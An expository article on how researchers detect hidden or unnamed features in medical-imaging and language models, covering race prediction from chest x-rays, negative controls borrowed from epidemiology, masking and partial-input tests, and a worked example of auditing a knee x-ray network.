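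The AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 for every group on new images from the same collection, and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from a different collection. Networks for chest CT scans reached 0.87 to 0.96, and those for mammograms reached 0.81. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists perform no better than chance at this task. An earlier study of 1,296 chest x-rays reached an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that its training method, which adapted a network from other collections, may have weakened the result.

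### Elimination of the listed candidates

The researchers then listed factors that might reveal race and tested them. In one kind of test, a model predicted race from such a factor without the image. If body build were the whole explanation, a model given only a patient's body-mass index should predict race about as well as a network given the x-ray.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
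| Chest x-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Disease labels, CheXpert | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The other tests kept the image but held a candidate explanation fixed or removed it. Among patients with similar body-mass index, the network's AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99. Among patients whose x-rays showed no disease, it was 0.91 to 0.95, about the same as for all patients. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team also cut off the brightest part of each image, where bone appears, and trained new networks on the altered images. These networks' AUC for Black patients was 0.96 in one collection and 0.94 in another.

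The paper's summary also reports that the AUC fell to 0.75 after training on data in which diseases were equally common across groups. Disease may matter more than the labels alone suggest, but the drop could also come from a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset often means discarding images.

Both kinds of test check whether the image contains information about a patient's race that the listed candidate properties lack. If the image predicts race much better than those properties do, or still predicts race among patients who are alike in them, then something else in the image must carry the extra information. This reasoning works by subtraction, so it can't describe what is left over. The leftover signal could be one unfamiliar property, many familiar ones that nobody listed, or a combination of listed ones that the simple models failed to capture.

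Elimination also rules out a candidate only in the form researchers measured. Body-mass index is a single number that leaves out where a person carries fat and muscle, which an x-ray shows. Fourteen yes-or-no disease labels leave out severity. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their bone test, because they could not check whether bone remained visible after they cut off the brightest pixels.

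### Filters, small images and missing regions

None of the listed factors explained the signal, so the researchers looked for where in the image it was. Any image is a sum of broad patterns that vary slowly across it and fine patterns that vary quickly. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns and blurs the image, while a high-pass filter keeps only edges and fine texture. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the blurring was severe. Those trained on high-pass images predicted it well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were x-rays.

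Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also tested narrow bands of detail one at a time in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study. For White patients, five of the six bands gave AUCs between 0.84 and 0.87, and the finest gave 0.75. So the signal was present at scales that people see well, not only in the high-frequency patterns that they can't perceive.

They shrank the images too, with these results for Black patients:

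| Image size in pixels | AUC |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.63 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.72 |
| 40 × 40 | 0.84 |
| 80 × 80 | 0.92 |
| 160 × 160 | 0.96 |
| 320 × 320 | 0.97 |

A picture of sixteen grey squares can't show a rib or a collarbone, so some of the signal must lie in the rough distribution of light and dark. But the AUC keeps rising as resolution increases to at least 160 pixels, so finer structure also adds a good deal.

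Next, the team divided each image into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. When the networks received only one square, the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 for the top three squares, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle three, and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom three. Networks also did better on images without the lungs (0.85 for Black patients) than on the lungs alone (0.74), and best on the whole image (0.94). Radiologists who examined heat maps found no consistent pattern in them.

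The signal's redundancy explains all these results. If the ribs and the collarbones both indicate race, a network can still use one when the other is removed. An investigator who removed features one at a time and took "no drop in AUC" to mean "not involved" would wrongly rule out both. Using only one region at a time avoids this error, and when the team did so, the top of the chest stood out.

Most of these experiments trained a new network on each kind of altered image, so they measure which parts of the data encode race but provide little evidence about which parts the original network relied on. For the heat map test, the researchers instead covered the highlighted regions and ran the original network again. Its AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The drop means that the network had been using those regions to some extent, unless the unfamiliar black rectangles themselves disrupted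 it.

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the features responsible, but they had shown beyond reasonable doubt that a signal existed. They could show this because hospitals had recorded each patient's race, which gave them a label to train a network to predict. If the signal had tracked a property that no hospital records, such as childhood diet, nobody could have run that experiment. The case therefore shows how to detect an unnamed feature that is associated with a named one, which is easier than detecting one with no such link.

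### Partial explanations

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) followed up the clue from the tiny images. They reduced each of 298,827 chest x-rays to the percentage of pixels at each level of grey, discarding all information about where the pixels were. A set of decision trees predicted race from these percentages with an AUC of 0.77, and a neural network reached 0.69.

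Gichoya and colleagues had also tested brightness, using average pixel values for different tissues, and got an AUC of 0.5. An average discards most of what a full count retains, so they had ruled out only one version of the right candidate. The counts are easy to compute, which makes them a named concept by the definition used here, but they don't show what produced them, because bone, fat, x-ray exposure and contrast-adjusting software all change how many pixels have a given shade. AUC also does not divide into shares, and the information in the counts may overlap with information in shapes, so an AUC of 0.77, though roughly halfway between 0.5 and 1, does not mean that the counts explain about half the signal.

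The way hospitals take x-rays also explains part of the signal. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) showed in two popular x-ray collections that the technical settings for taking and processing an image influence networks trained to predict race. This influence partly reflects differences in how the original hospitals imaged their patients. Lotter then adjusted for the settings without using information about race, which reduced the tendency to miss disease in underserved groups.

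This weakens one of Gichoya and colleagues' original arguments, that all patients within two of their collections went through the same locations and processes, "presumably independently of race". They also found that the signal survived when all the images came from one machine or one hospital site, and that networks worked on other hospitals' images. These findings are evidence that the signal doesn't come from a quirk of one scanner or hospital, but weaker evidence that it doesn't come from a practice many hospitals share, such as x-raying very ill patients in bed.

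*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) includes figures that allow a rough estimate of how well one such setting predicts race. X-rays can pass through the chest from back to front, the usual method for patients who can stand, or from front to back. In the paper's data, 31.1% of Black patients' images were back-to-front, compared with 24.1% of White patients' images. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two percentages, or 0.5 + 0.070/2 = 0.535. Direction alone would therefore be a very weak predictor of race in that collection and would explain little of the signal, though other settings could add to it.

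The same study proposes visible cues, based on experts' descriptions of what changed when x-rays were altered to make one attribute stronger or weaker. As the score for "Black" rose, bones stood out more and the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs. As the score fell, the upper lungs became larger. The collarbones and upper lungs are in the top third of the image, where single squares had worked best. According to the study, no racial difference in lung volume is known, and the finding on lung volume may reflect social and environmental differences. The position of the collarbones may depend partly on the direction of the x-rays and the patient's posture.

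Several features now partly describe the signal, including grey levels, image settings, bones and collarbones, but no combination of them has reproduced an AUC of 0.97 or more. The best AUC from a description that leaves out the image's structure is still 0.77.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, asked whether simple changes to the image could keep the signal out of a diagnostic network. The changes were masking, which blacked out everything far from the lungs, cropping, which cut the image to a rectangle around them, and CLAHE, which evened out local contrast. They trained networks on images from Boston to diagnose disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race from each network's internal state.

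| Preprocessing | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Diagnostic AUC, Boston | Diagnostic AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the AUC for predicting race at Stanford with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but had no such effect in Boston. They used the Stanford images only for testing, so the layer that predicted race was trained on Boston images. The lower AUC could mean that the networks trained on cropped images encoded less about race, or only that the layer trained on one hospital's images worked less well on the other's. Training a new layer on Stanford images would distinguish these explanations.

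Even without preprocessing, race was much harder to read from these networks than from earlier ones. Sutariya and Petersen had adopted several precautions from previous research, such as using only frontal images and randomly rotating and flipping them during training. These may have helped, but the study also used different racial groups and selected patients differently, so the drop has no single clear cause.

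### Whether diagnostic networks use the signal

Networks trained to recognise race show that medical images contain information about it. A hospital would use a network trained to recognise disease, so the important question is whether that network's diagnoses depend on this information. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained on disease, froze it and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. They inferred that diagnostic networks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. In the journal version of the paper, they also wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", though they acknowledged that they measured no new differences in diagnosis.

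Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the test with controls that the original lacked. On the Stanford images, they read race from four frozen networks:

| What the frozen network had learned from | Race AUC |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, labelled for disease | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| X-rays of White patients only, labelled for disease | 0.77 to 0.79 |
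| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67 to 0.75 |

The third network had never processed an x-ray before the test, yet race was about as easy to predict from it as from the diagnostic network. General-purpose edge and texture detectors evidently preserve enough of an x-ray for a new final layer to predict race. The original test would therefore have given much the same result whether or not the diagnostic network had learned anything about race.

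Glocker and colleagues next examined the differences in diagnosis. On the original Stanford test images, the network wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients who had a finding as having none, compared with 20% of White patients. But the groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was. When the researchers redrew the test set to even out these differences, the figure was 20% for both groups. The gaps at each hospital were also much the same whether the network had been trained there or at the other hospital, which suggests that they came mostly from the make-up of the test images.

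The gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. On the redrawn Stanford test set, the network detected 78% of effusions in White patients, 80% in Asian patients and 72% in Black patients. The main direction separating sick from healthy patients in the network's internal state didn't visibly separate patients by race, but its final scores for effusion differed between Black and White patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race. They caution that their methods could miss a weak link, and that doctors may have systematically misdiagnosed some groups, which would put errors in the labels.

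Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared many networks and concluded the opposite, that medical AI does use demographic shortcuts. They measured how well race, age or sex could be read from each network and how much its rate of missed diagnoses differed between groups. Networks that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.82 for age and the "no finding" label. They also trained networks with methods designed to counter shortcuts, which could close the gaps on images from the same hospital with little loss of accuracy. In one such method, a second network predicts the patient's group from the first network's internal state, and the first is penalised whenever the prediction is correct.

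This is better evidence than a single frozen network can provide, because a harmless trace of race should not predict the size of the errors. But the correlation could be confounded, like the link between coffee and lung disease. The networks differed in their training settings, and a setting that makes a network absorb more detail might increase both its encoding of race and its errors on smaller groups. The retraining experiments partly answer this objection, because the researchers deliberately changed what the network encoded. However, a method that gives more weight to the worst-served group also closed gaps, though it wasn't designed to erase anything, so a gap that closes after retraining doesn't prove that race had caused it. The gaps in this study also include differences in how common a disease is in each group, which accounted for some of the gaps that Glocker and colleagues examined.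 Yang and colleagues themselves note that a network may encode demographic information without using it.

A newer experiment tried to remove the signal directly. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six general-purpose image models using 230,697 x-rays from Boston. They kept each model frozen and trained a simple classifier on its output to detect ten findings. They then subtracted the part of the output that race could linearly predict and trained the classifier again. Before the subtraction, race could be predicted from the output with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018. Removing race also barely changed the difference in diagnostic AUC between racial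 groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

These figures favour the view that race is encoded but little used, though the test could understate reliance in several ways. A more flexible classifier could still predict race from the altered output with an AUC of 0.91, so the subtraction had removed only the simplest form of the signal. Retraining also allowed the diagnostic classifier to replace what it had lost with correlated features. The test therefore shows that a classifier can do without the race direction, but it doesn't show that the original one ignored it. AUC also fails to detect one important kind of harm. If a network lowered every Black patient's disease score by the same amount, the ranking among Black patients would not change, and neither would their AUC, but more of them would fall below the threshold for treatment.

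Present evidence does not establish that diagnostic networks generally rely on race, or that the signal is harmless. The evidence for reliance is strongest for pleural effusion. Glocker and colleagues still found a gap between racial groups after balancing the test set, and Yang and colleagues found that the gap was larger in networks that encoded race more strongly. However, faulty labels could explain the gap even for this condition.

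A direct test for a racial shortcut would be to change only the race signal in an x-ray and check whether the network's diagnosis changes. Nobody can yet make that edit cleanly, because the signal is spread over almost the whole image and mixed with anatomy needed for diagnosis. An indirect test is to train a network only on White patients, so that it can't learn a link between race and disease. If its effusion gap were much smaller than that of a network trained on everyone, a racial shortcut would be a plausible cause of the difference. If the gap were just as large, the result would be harder to interpret, since the network might do worse on Black patients simply because it had never been trained on their x-rays.

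## Negative controls: testing for an effect that should not exist

A negative control is a test in which the effect of interest is impossible, so any association it finds must have some other source. Laboratory scientists routinely repeat an experiment without its active ingredient. If the same result appears, something else must be producing it. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit Marc Lipsitch and two colleagues with popularising the term in epidemiology in 2010. Lipsitch's team described negative control outcomes, which the exposure can't affect, and negative control exposures, which can't affect the outcome. In either case, investigators repeat their original analysis with the control in place of the real variable.

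Many studies had found that elderly people who got a flu vaccine were far less likely to die during the flu season than those who did not. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) also compared the two groups before and after the season, in a cohort of 72,527 people aged 65 and over. Hardly any flu circulates at those times, so a real benefit should appear only during the season. But the difference was largest before the season, when vaccinated people had 0.39 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people, compared with 0.56 times during the season and 0.74 times after it. The most likely reason is that people who were already very ill in the autumn tended not to get vaccinated.

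Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, describe another control from this research. After the flu season, vaccinated people's risk of going to hospital, relative to unvaccinated people's, was 0.82 for influenza and 0.83 for injuries. A flu vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, but people who look after their health may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to avoid accidents.

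A negative control can also test whether a correction for bias works. The medical news outlet MDedge reported on a 2008 pneumonia study by Michael L. Jackson and colleagues. Vaccination appeared to cut the risk of pneumonia by 40% before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not have caused such a benefit. Once the researchers adjusted for frailty and illness, the apparent benefit essentially disappeared, which suggested that the adjustment had worked.

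Control exposures follow the same logic. If a mother's smoking harms her baby in the womb, it should be linked to the baby's health much more strongly than the father's smoking is. If the two links are equally strong, something about the family is probably responsible. Researchers who study air pollution use future pollution as a control because it can't cause asthma attacks that have already happened.

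### What makes a control informative

In the coffee study described earlier, coffee was harmless, but coffee drinkers had 2.3 times the risk of lung disease because more of them smoked. Suppose the investigators, who never recorded smoking, compare coffee drinkers and non-drinkers on two control outcomes that coffee doesn't affect. Gum disease occurs in 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, and hay fever occurs in 10% of both.

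| | Gum disease | Hay fever |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 coffee drinkers (600 smoke) | 140 | 100 |
| 1,000 non-drinkers (200 smoke) | 80 | 100 |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 1 |

The gum disease control shows that the two groups differ in some way the investigators haven't recorded. The hay fever control misses this difference because smoking doesn't affect hay fever, so investigators who used only that control would have gained false confidence in their result. A control is informative only if it shares the hidden causes of the real comparison, a condition Shi and colleagues call U-comparability, where *U* is the hidden factor.

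No test can confirm this condition without further assumptions, because nobody has measured *U*. Investigators have to argue for it from what they know of the subject, and they rarely do. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of the papers explained why the control should share the hidden causes of the real comparison, and 43.5% did not specify which kind of bias the control was meant to detect.

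Investigators can still use the method to detect a hidden factor that nobody has thought of, as long as they find an outcome that probably varies with it. Injuries were a good control for any trait that makes people careful about their health, whether or not anyone could list those traits.

A control that shows no association is weaker evidence than one that shows an association. There may have been too few cases to detect a difference, two biases may have cancelled each other out, or the control may have missed one of the hidden causes. Bots and colleagues add that controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that shrink associations, such as recording patients under the wrong diagnosis. They advise researchers to decide in advance what will count as a null result.

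A negative control can also give a false alarm. Measurement error or missing data can make it show an association even if no hidden factor distorts the real comparison (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, *Negative controls*, 2023).

### Correcting with two controls, calibrating with many

A single control can reveal a hidden factor without measuring how much bias that factor causes. Coffee drinkers had 1.75 times the risk of gum disease but 2.3 times the risk of lung disease, because smoking affects the two diseases to different degrees. Shi and colleagues explain how adding a control exposure makes it possible to estimate the bias in one outcome from the bias in the other. Their method belongs to proximal causal inference, which treats controls as imperfect stand-ins for the hidden factor.

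Suppose the investigators also recorded who owns a cigarette lighter. Owning one causes neither disease, but smokers are more likely to have one. The investigators fit a linear model for each disease, with coffee and lighter ownership as predictors. The models give these differences in risk, in percentage points:

| | Lung disease | Gum disease |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks coffee | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Owns a lighter | 4.5 | 7.5 |

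Both numbers for the lighter come entirely from smoking. Their ratio, 4.5/7.5 = 0.6, means that smoking adds 0.6 times as many points to the risk of lung disease as to the risk of gum disease. Coffee's 4.5 points for gum disease also come entirely from smoking, so smoking must account for 4.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 points of coffee's association with lung disease. That is the whole association, and coffee's true effect is zero. If *A* is the exposure, *Y* the outcome, *Z* the control exposure and *W* the control outcome, and *d*(*A*, *Y*) is the coefficient of *A* in the model for *Y*, then:

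true effect of *A* on *Y* = *d*(*A*, *Y*) − *d*(*A*, *W*) × *d*(*Z*, *Y*) / *d*(*Z*, *W*).

The formula fails if *d*(*Z*, *W*) is close to zero, which happens when the controls barely track the hidden factor. Shi and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need linear models, but it requires controls that vary enough to reflect the variation in the hidden factor. If the hidden factor has two values, such as smoking and not smoking, each control needs at least two.

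That requirement limits the method in an audit of a neural network, because an unnamed feature could be any pattern in many thousands of pixels, and two simple records are unlikely to track all of it. The calculation also does not identify the hidden factor. It would be the same if the factor were a job that exposed people to smoke and gave them a reason to own a lighter.

Schuemie argues in *Method Validity* that nobody can know all the hidden causes behind a comparison, and that a control with exactly the same ones probably doesn't exist. He therefore uses many controls, typically 50 to 100, and assumes that their biases are representative of the bias in the real comparison. The spread of their results shows what the method produces when the true effect is zero.

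Suppose a drug appears to multiply the risk of some disease by 1.5. Analysts work with the logarithm of this ratio, 0.405, and suppose its standard error is 0.15. The usual test divides one by the other and gets 2.7. If the drug had no effect and the study no bias, a result this extreme would occur with a probability of only 0.007. But suppose that the same method, applied to the controls, gives an average ratio of 1.2 (a logarithm of 0.182), and that their biases have a standard deviation of 0.2. The calibrated test is then:

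(0.405 − 0.182) / √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.89.

The probability rises to 0.37, so the finding is unremarkable for a method with this much bias. But calibration also makes it more likely that real effects will be dismissed. According to Bots and colleagues, it works best when the controls share the hidden causes of the real comparison, so a large collection of controls doesn't remove the original difficulty.

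Schuemie also warns against controls with no potential for bias. The last digit of a person's social security number is practically random, so it would pass every test and reveal nothing.

### Predicting diet from knees

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained neural networks to predict from knee x-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 x-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. A knee x-ray should not reveal either habit, so these were control outcomes in Lipsitch's sense. The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

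Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the hidden signals included differences in x-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and that a network could also learn to predict the year of an x-ray. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken an x-ray. Centres serve different populations with different diets, so a network that can recognise the centre can do somewhat better than chance at predicting whether a patient eats beans. The centre is a confounder, as smoking was in the coffee study.

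A control outcome can expose a hidden feature, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the images encode that feature. The AUC for beans is low, but the x-rays could still encode the centre strongly. Even a network that recognised every centre perfectly would predict beans poorly if diets differed only slightly between centres.

Beer drinking is a less clean control than bean eating because men and women differ in both how much they drink and the size of their knees, so a network could predict beer drinking partly from anatomy. Sex would then be a hidden common cause that an existing concept describes. An auditor should check how well age, sex, weight and clinical centre predict the control outcome without the image before concluding that an unnamed feature is present, as Gichoya and colleagues did for race.

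When the researchers prevented a network from learning one of these signals, it learned another that it had previously ignored. Attempts to remove the bias had little success. The race signal in chest x-rays was similarly redundant.

The bean experiment used new networks trained specifically to predict beans, so it shows what the x-rays encode but provides little evidence about what any existing diagnostic network relies on. Koback and colleagues found that patients' outcomes also differed between centres, so a network trained on these x-rays to predict an outcome could improve its predictions by recognising the centre, though it would not necessarily do so.

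Control outcomes are more directly useful for testing claims of discovery. Suppose researchers report that a network can predict a patient's risk of depression from knee x-rays, with an AUC of 0.65. They could follow Schuemie and train the same kind of network to predict each of 50 questionnaire answers that a knee x-ray can't show. If those networks typically scored between 0.55 and 0.70, the depression result would need no medical explanation. This closely follows the epidemiological method, which also tests what a procedure produces when there is nothing to find.

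### Images with the evidence removed

Control exposures also have a counterpart for neural networks. Researchers remove the part of the image that contains the evidence and check whether the network can still predict the disease, instead of training it to predict something the image can't show.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that diagnosed the disease from chest x-rays with accuracy above 90%. Most took all their Covid images from one public collection and their other images from different ones, so a network could get the right answer by recognising the collection. Maguolo and Nanni (*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, 2020) covered the centre of each x-ray with a black square, which hid most of the lungs, and trained networks to identify which of four collections the image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92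 for every pair of collections, even after they evened out the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions.

They then trained networks to separate the Covid collection from two of the others, still with the lungs covered, and took the non-Covid test images from the remaining one. If the borders held no usable signal, the AUC would be 0.5. It was 0.68 and 0.62 with two of the collections held out, and only 0.36 to 0.42 with the third, which contained children's x-rays. The networks tended to rate the children's x-rays as more likely to be Covid than the actual Covid images, probably because the children's x-rays resembled neither of the collections the networks had learned to label "not Covid". An AUC below 0.5 can therefore show reliance on the source of an image as clearly as one above 0.5.

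Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed evidence in stages from photographs of moles and skin cancers. They blacked out the lesion but kept its outline, then hid the outline under a black box, and finally enlarged any small boxes to cover about 70% of the picture. They trained and tested new networks at each stage. Performance fell as they removed more, but even at the last stage the AUC was above 0.67, the score of 157 dermatologists on a set of intact photographs. The result persisted when the training and test images came from different collections. As a further check, the researchers trained a network on blank images, and its AUC was 0.5.

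The comparison with dermatologists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dermatologists judged different and possibly harder photographs. On one of the two collections, a simple seven-point medical checklist reached an AUC of 0.917. Chance is a better baseline for the networks, which clearly scored above it.

Bissoto and colleagues state that the last stage left no medically relevant information, which is slightly too strong. They enlarged boxes that were too small but left bigger ones unchanged, so box size still indicated which lesions were largest, and melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles. They also centred each box on its lesion, so its position showed where the lesion was in the picture. When evidence is hidden under a mask, keeping the mask's size and position the same in every image prevents these leaks. Otherwise, a separate test can show whether the mask alone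 predicts the answer.

Both studies trained new networks on the altered images, so like the bean experiment, they show what the data encode. *Mask of Truth* comes closer to an audit because it also took networks trained on whole chest x-rays and tested them on masked ones. For all five conditions examined, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. On lungs alone, they scored near or below chance for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and partial lung collapse.

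Some conditions might leave visible signs outside the lungs, so the researchers also asked a radiology resident to read images with the lungs masked. The resident found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease, and one of the two was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left in view. One doctor and 35 cases are a small sample, but the result makes it less likely that the networks used ordinary medical signs outside the lungs.

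The researchers also trained a simple model on only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the x-ray. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition. New networks trained on x-rays with a box over the lungs had a higher AUC for every condition, so the borders of the images contained more than those three facts. But on x-rays from another source, the same networks had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58, so most of what they had learned from the borders was specific to the original hospital.

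The test on existing networks has a weakness that training new ones avoids. A chest x-ray with a lung-shaped hole is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network may behave differently on it than on x-rays of real patients. The near-chance scores on lungs alone may show only that the black surroundings disrupted the networks. When the researchers widened the visible region beyond the edges of the lungs, the scores rose almost to the level for whole images. The added strip could contain a shortcut or the context that the networks needed to interpret the lungs.

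A high score is harder to dismiss, because a network that still ranks sick patients above healthy ones when the lungs are missing must be responding to something in the rest of the image. It might rely on this less when the lungs are visible, so the score is evidence that the network can use the shortcut, but only indirect evidence that it does so in practice.

Low scores with the evidence hidden don't rule out a shortcut either, because the shortcut can lie inside the region that contains the evidence. In photographs of the eye, doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Mask of Truth* tested new networks that had an AUC of 0.44 when a box hid the disc and 0.78 when they received only the disc, as expected if they had learned the disease. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible region around the disc for only the glaucoma patients,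 the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the apparent size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

### Questions with a part missing

Language researchers have used similar tests for years. In natural language inference, a network receives a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier this way in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. It got about 67% right on one large collection, SNLI, and 53% on another, MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common answer would score about 35%. The people paid to write the hypotheses had left clues to the answer in their wording. For example, they often wrote contradictions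 by adding a negative word such as "nobody".

A low score would not have shown that the collections were free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed datasets with trivial shortcuts that appear only when both parts of the input are present. For example, a network might answer "implies" whenever the two sentences share most of their words, and no test on hypotheses alone could detect this.

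Researchers can run a version of this test on large language models without new training. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests but withheld the questions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer position. A prompt without a question is also less unusual for a language model than an image of a chest without lungs is for an image classifier, because language models have been trained on many kinds of text.

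But Balepur and colleagues also found that the models could sometimes work out the missing question from the choices. Someone who reads "Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Nice" might guess that the question is about the capital of France and choose Paris, which is a sensible inference rather than a shortcut. A partial input is a valid negative control only if the missing part can't be reconstructed from the rest.

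### Random networks and random labels

Auditors can also use negative controls to test their own tools. If an explanation method gives the same result for a trained network and for one with random weights, the result can't reflect anything the network learned. Glocker and colleagues used this kind of control when they tried to predict race using an untrained network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training images. The heat maps from some methods, including the plain gradient, changed as they should. Randomising the higher layers barely changed the heat maps from Guided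 Backprop. That method largely picks out conspicuous edges in the picture, which helps explain its false alarms on planted shortcuts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often judge the dictionary by having another language model describe what activates each entry, then scoring how well the description predicts new activations. Sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights got scores similar to those for properly trained models. A random model has learned nothing about language, but its internal state still reflects which words are in the text, which is enough to produce entries that are easy to describe.

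*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. With parts of the dictionary fixed at random values, the entries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary. So an auditor can't take an entry's clear description as evidence that the model learned or uses the feature. Some entries may still be meaningful, but this kind of score can't distinguish them from the rest.

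Schuemie's warning about social security numbers applies to random controls. The random sets of pictures that TCAV uses for comparison have no systematic link to anything, so they detect only directions that arise by chance. They could not reveal TCAV's error about the coloured bars, which came from a real correlation between colour and orientation. A better control would be another concept that correlates just as strongly with the right answer, in a network known to ignore that concept.

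### An audit from start to finish

The bean experiment has a weakness for an auditor because it required a new network. The auditor can instead test the same control outcome against the scores of the network already in use. Those scores depend only on the image, so if they still differ between people who avoid beans and people who don't after the auditor has accounted for every named concept, the network must be responding to something else in the image.

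Suppose a hospital group wants to audit a network that scores knee x-rays for arthritis. The group has x-rays that weren't used in training, the patients' questionnaires, and radiologists' measurements of each joint. The auditors suspect that the network responds to how or where an x-ray was taken. For the control, they choose whether a patient avoids eating beans, because a knee can't show this and because diet and arthritis both vary between the group's clinics. They reject shoe size because a knee partly shows it, and the last digit of a phone number because it is unrelated to anything else.

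The auditors pair 1,000 patients who avoid beans with 1,000 who don't, matching each pair on arthritis grade, age, sex, weight and the width of the gap between the bones. They count the pairs in which the bean avoider gets the higher arthritis score. If the network responded only to the matched features, the two scores would differ only by chance, and the count would fall between about 470 and 530 in 95% of such audits. The auditors write this range down before they look at any scores. With only 100 pairs, the range would be about 40% to 60% of pairs, and the audit could miss even a fairly large difference.

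Suppose the count is 560. To check their procedure, the auditors shuffle the bean answers and repeat the matching and counting many times. If the shuffled counts also cluster around 560, there is a mistake in the procedure. If they centre on 500 but spread more widely than expected, perhaps because some patients appear in several pairs, the auditors should compare 560 with that wider range.

If the count passes this check, the network is using something that the matching left out. That could still be real arthritis, if bean avoiders have slightly worse joints in a way that the measurements missed. The auditors therefore cover the joint in every image with a rectangle of the same size and position, and run the network again on the same pairs. If bean avoiders still score higher, damage inside the joint can't be the reason. To make sure the rectangle itself isn't producing the difference, they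 repeat the test with black, grey and blurred rectangles. A count near 500 would be hard to interpret, because the network may not work on covered knees.

Next, to try to identify the feature, they form new pairs in which both patients also attended the same clinic, and count again. If the count drops to around 500, the feature is probably something that differs between clinics, such as the machine or the position of the leg, and they can narrow it down by matching on each of those in turn. If the count stays near 560, the feature varies within clinics, and they have detected it without being able to name it.

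The auditors could also test 50 questionnaire answers instead of one. They would then be more likely to include one that tracks the hidden feature, though they would have to allow for the few that exceed the range by chance. They would still miss a feature that varies with none of the 50.

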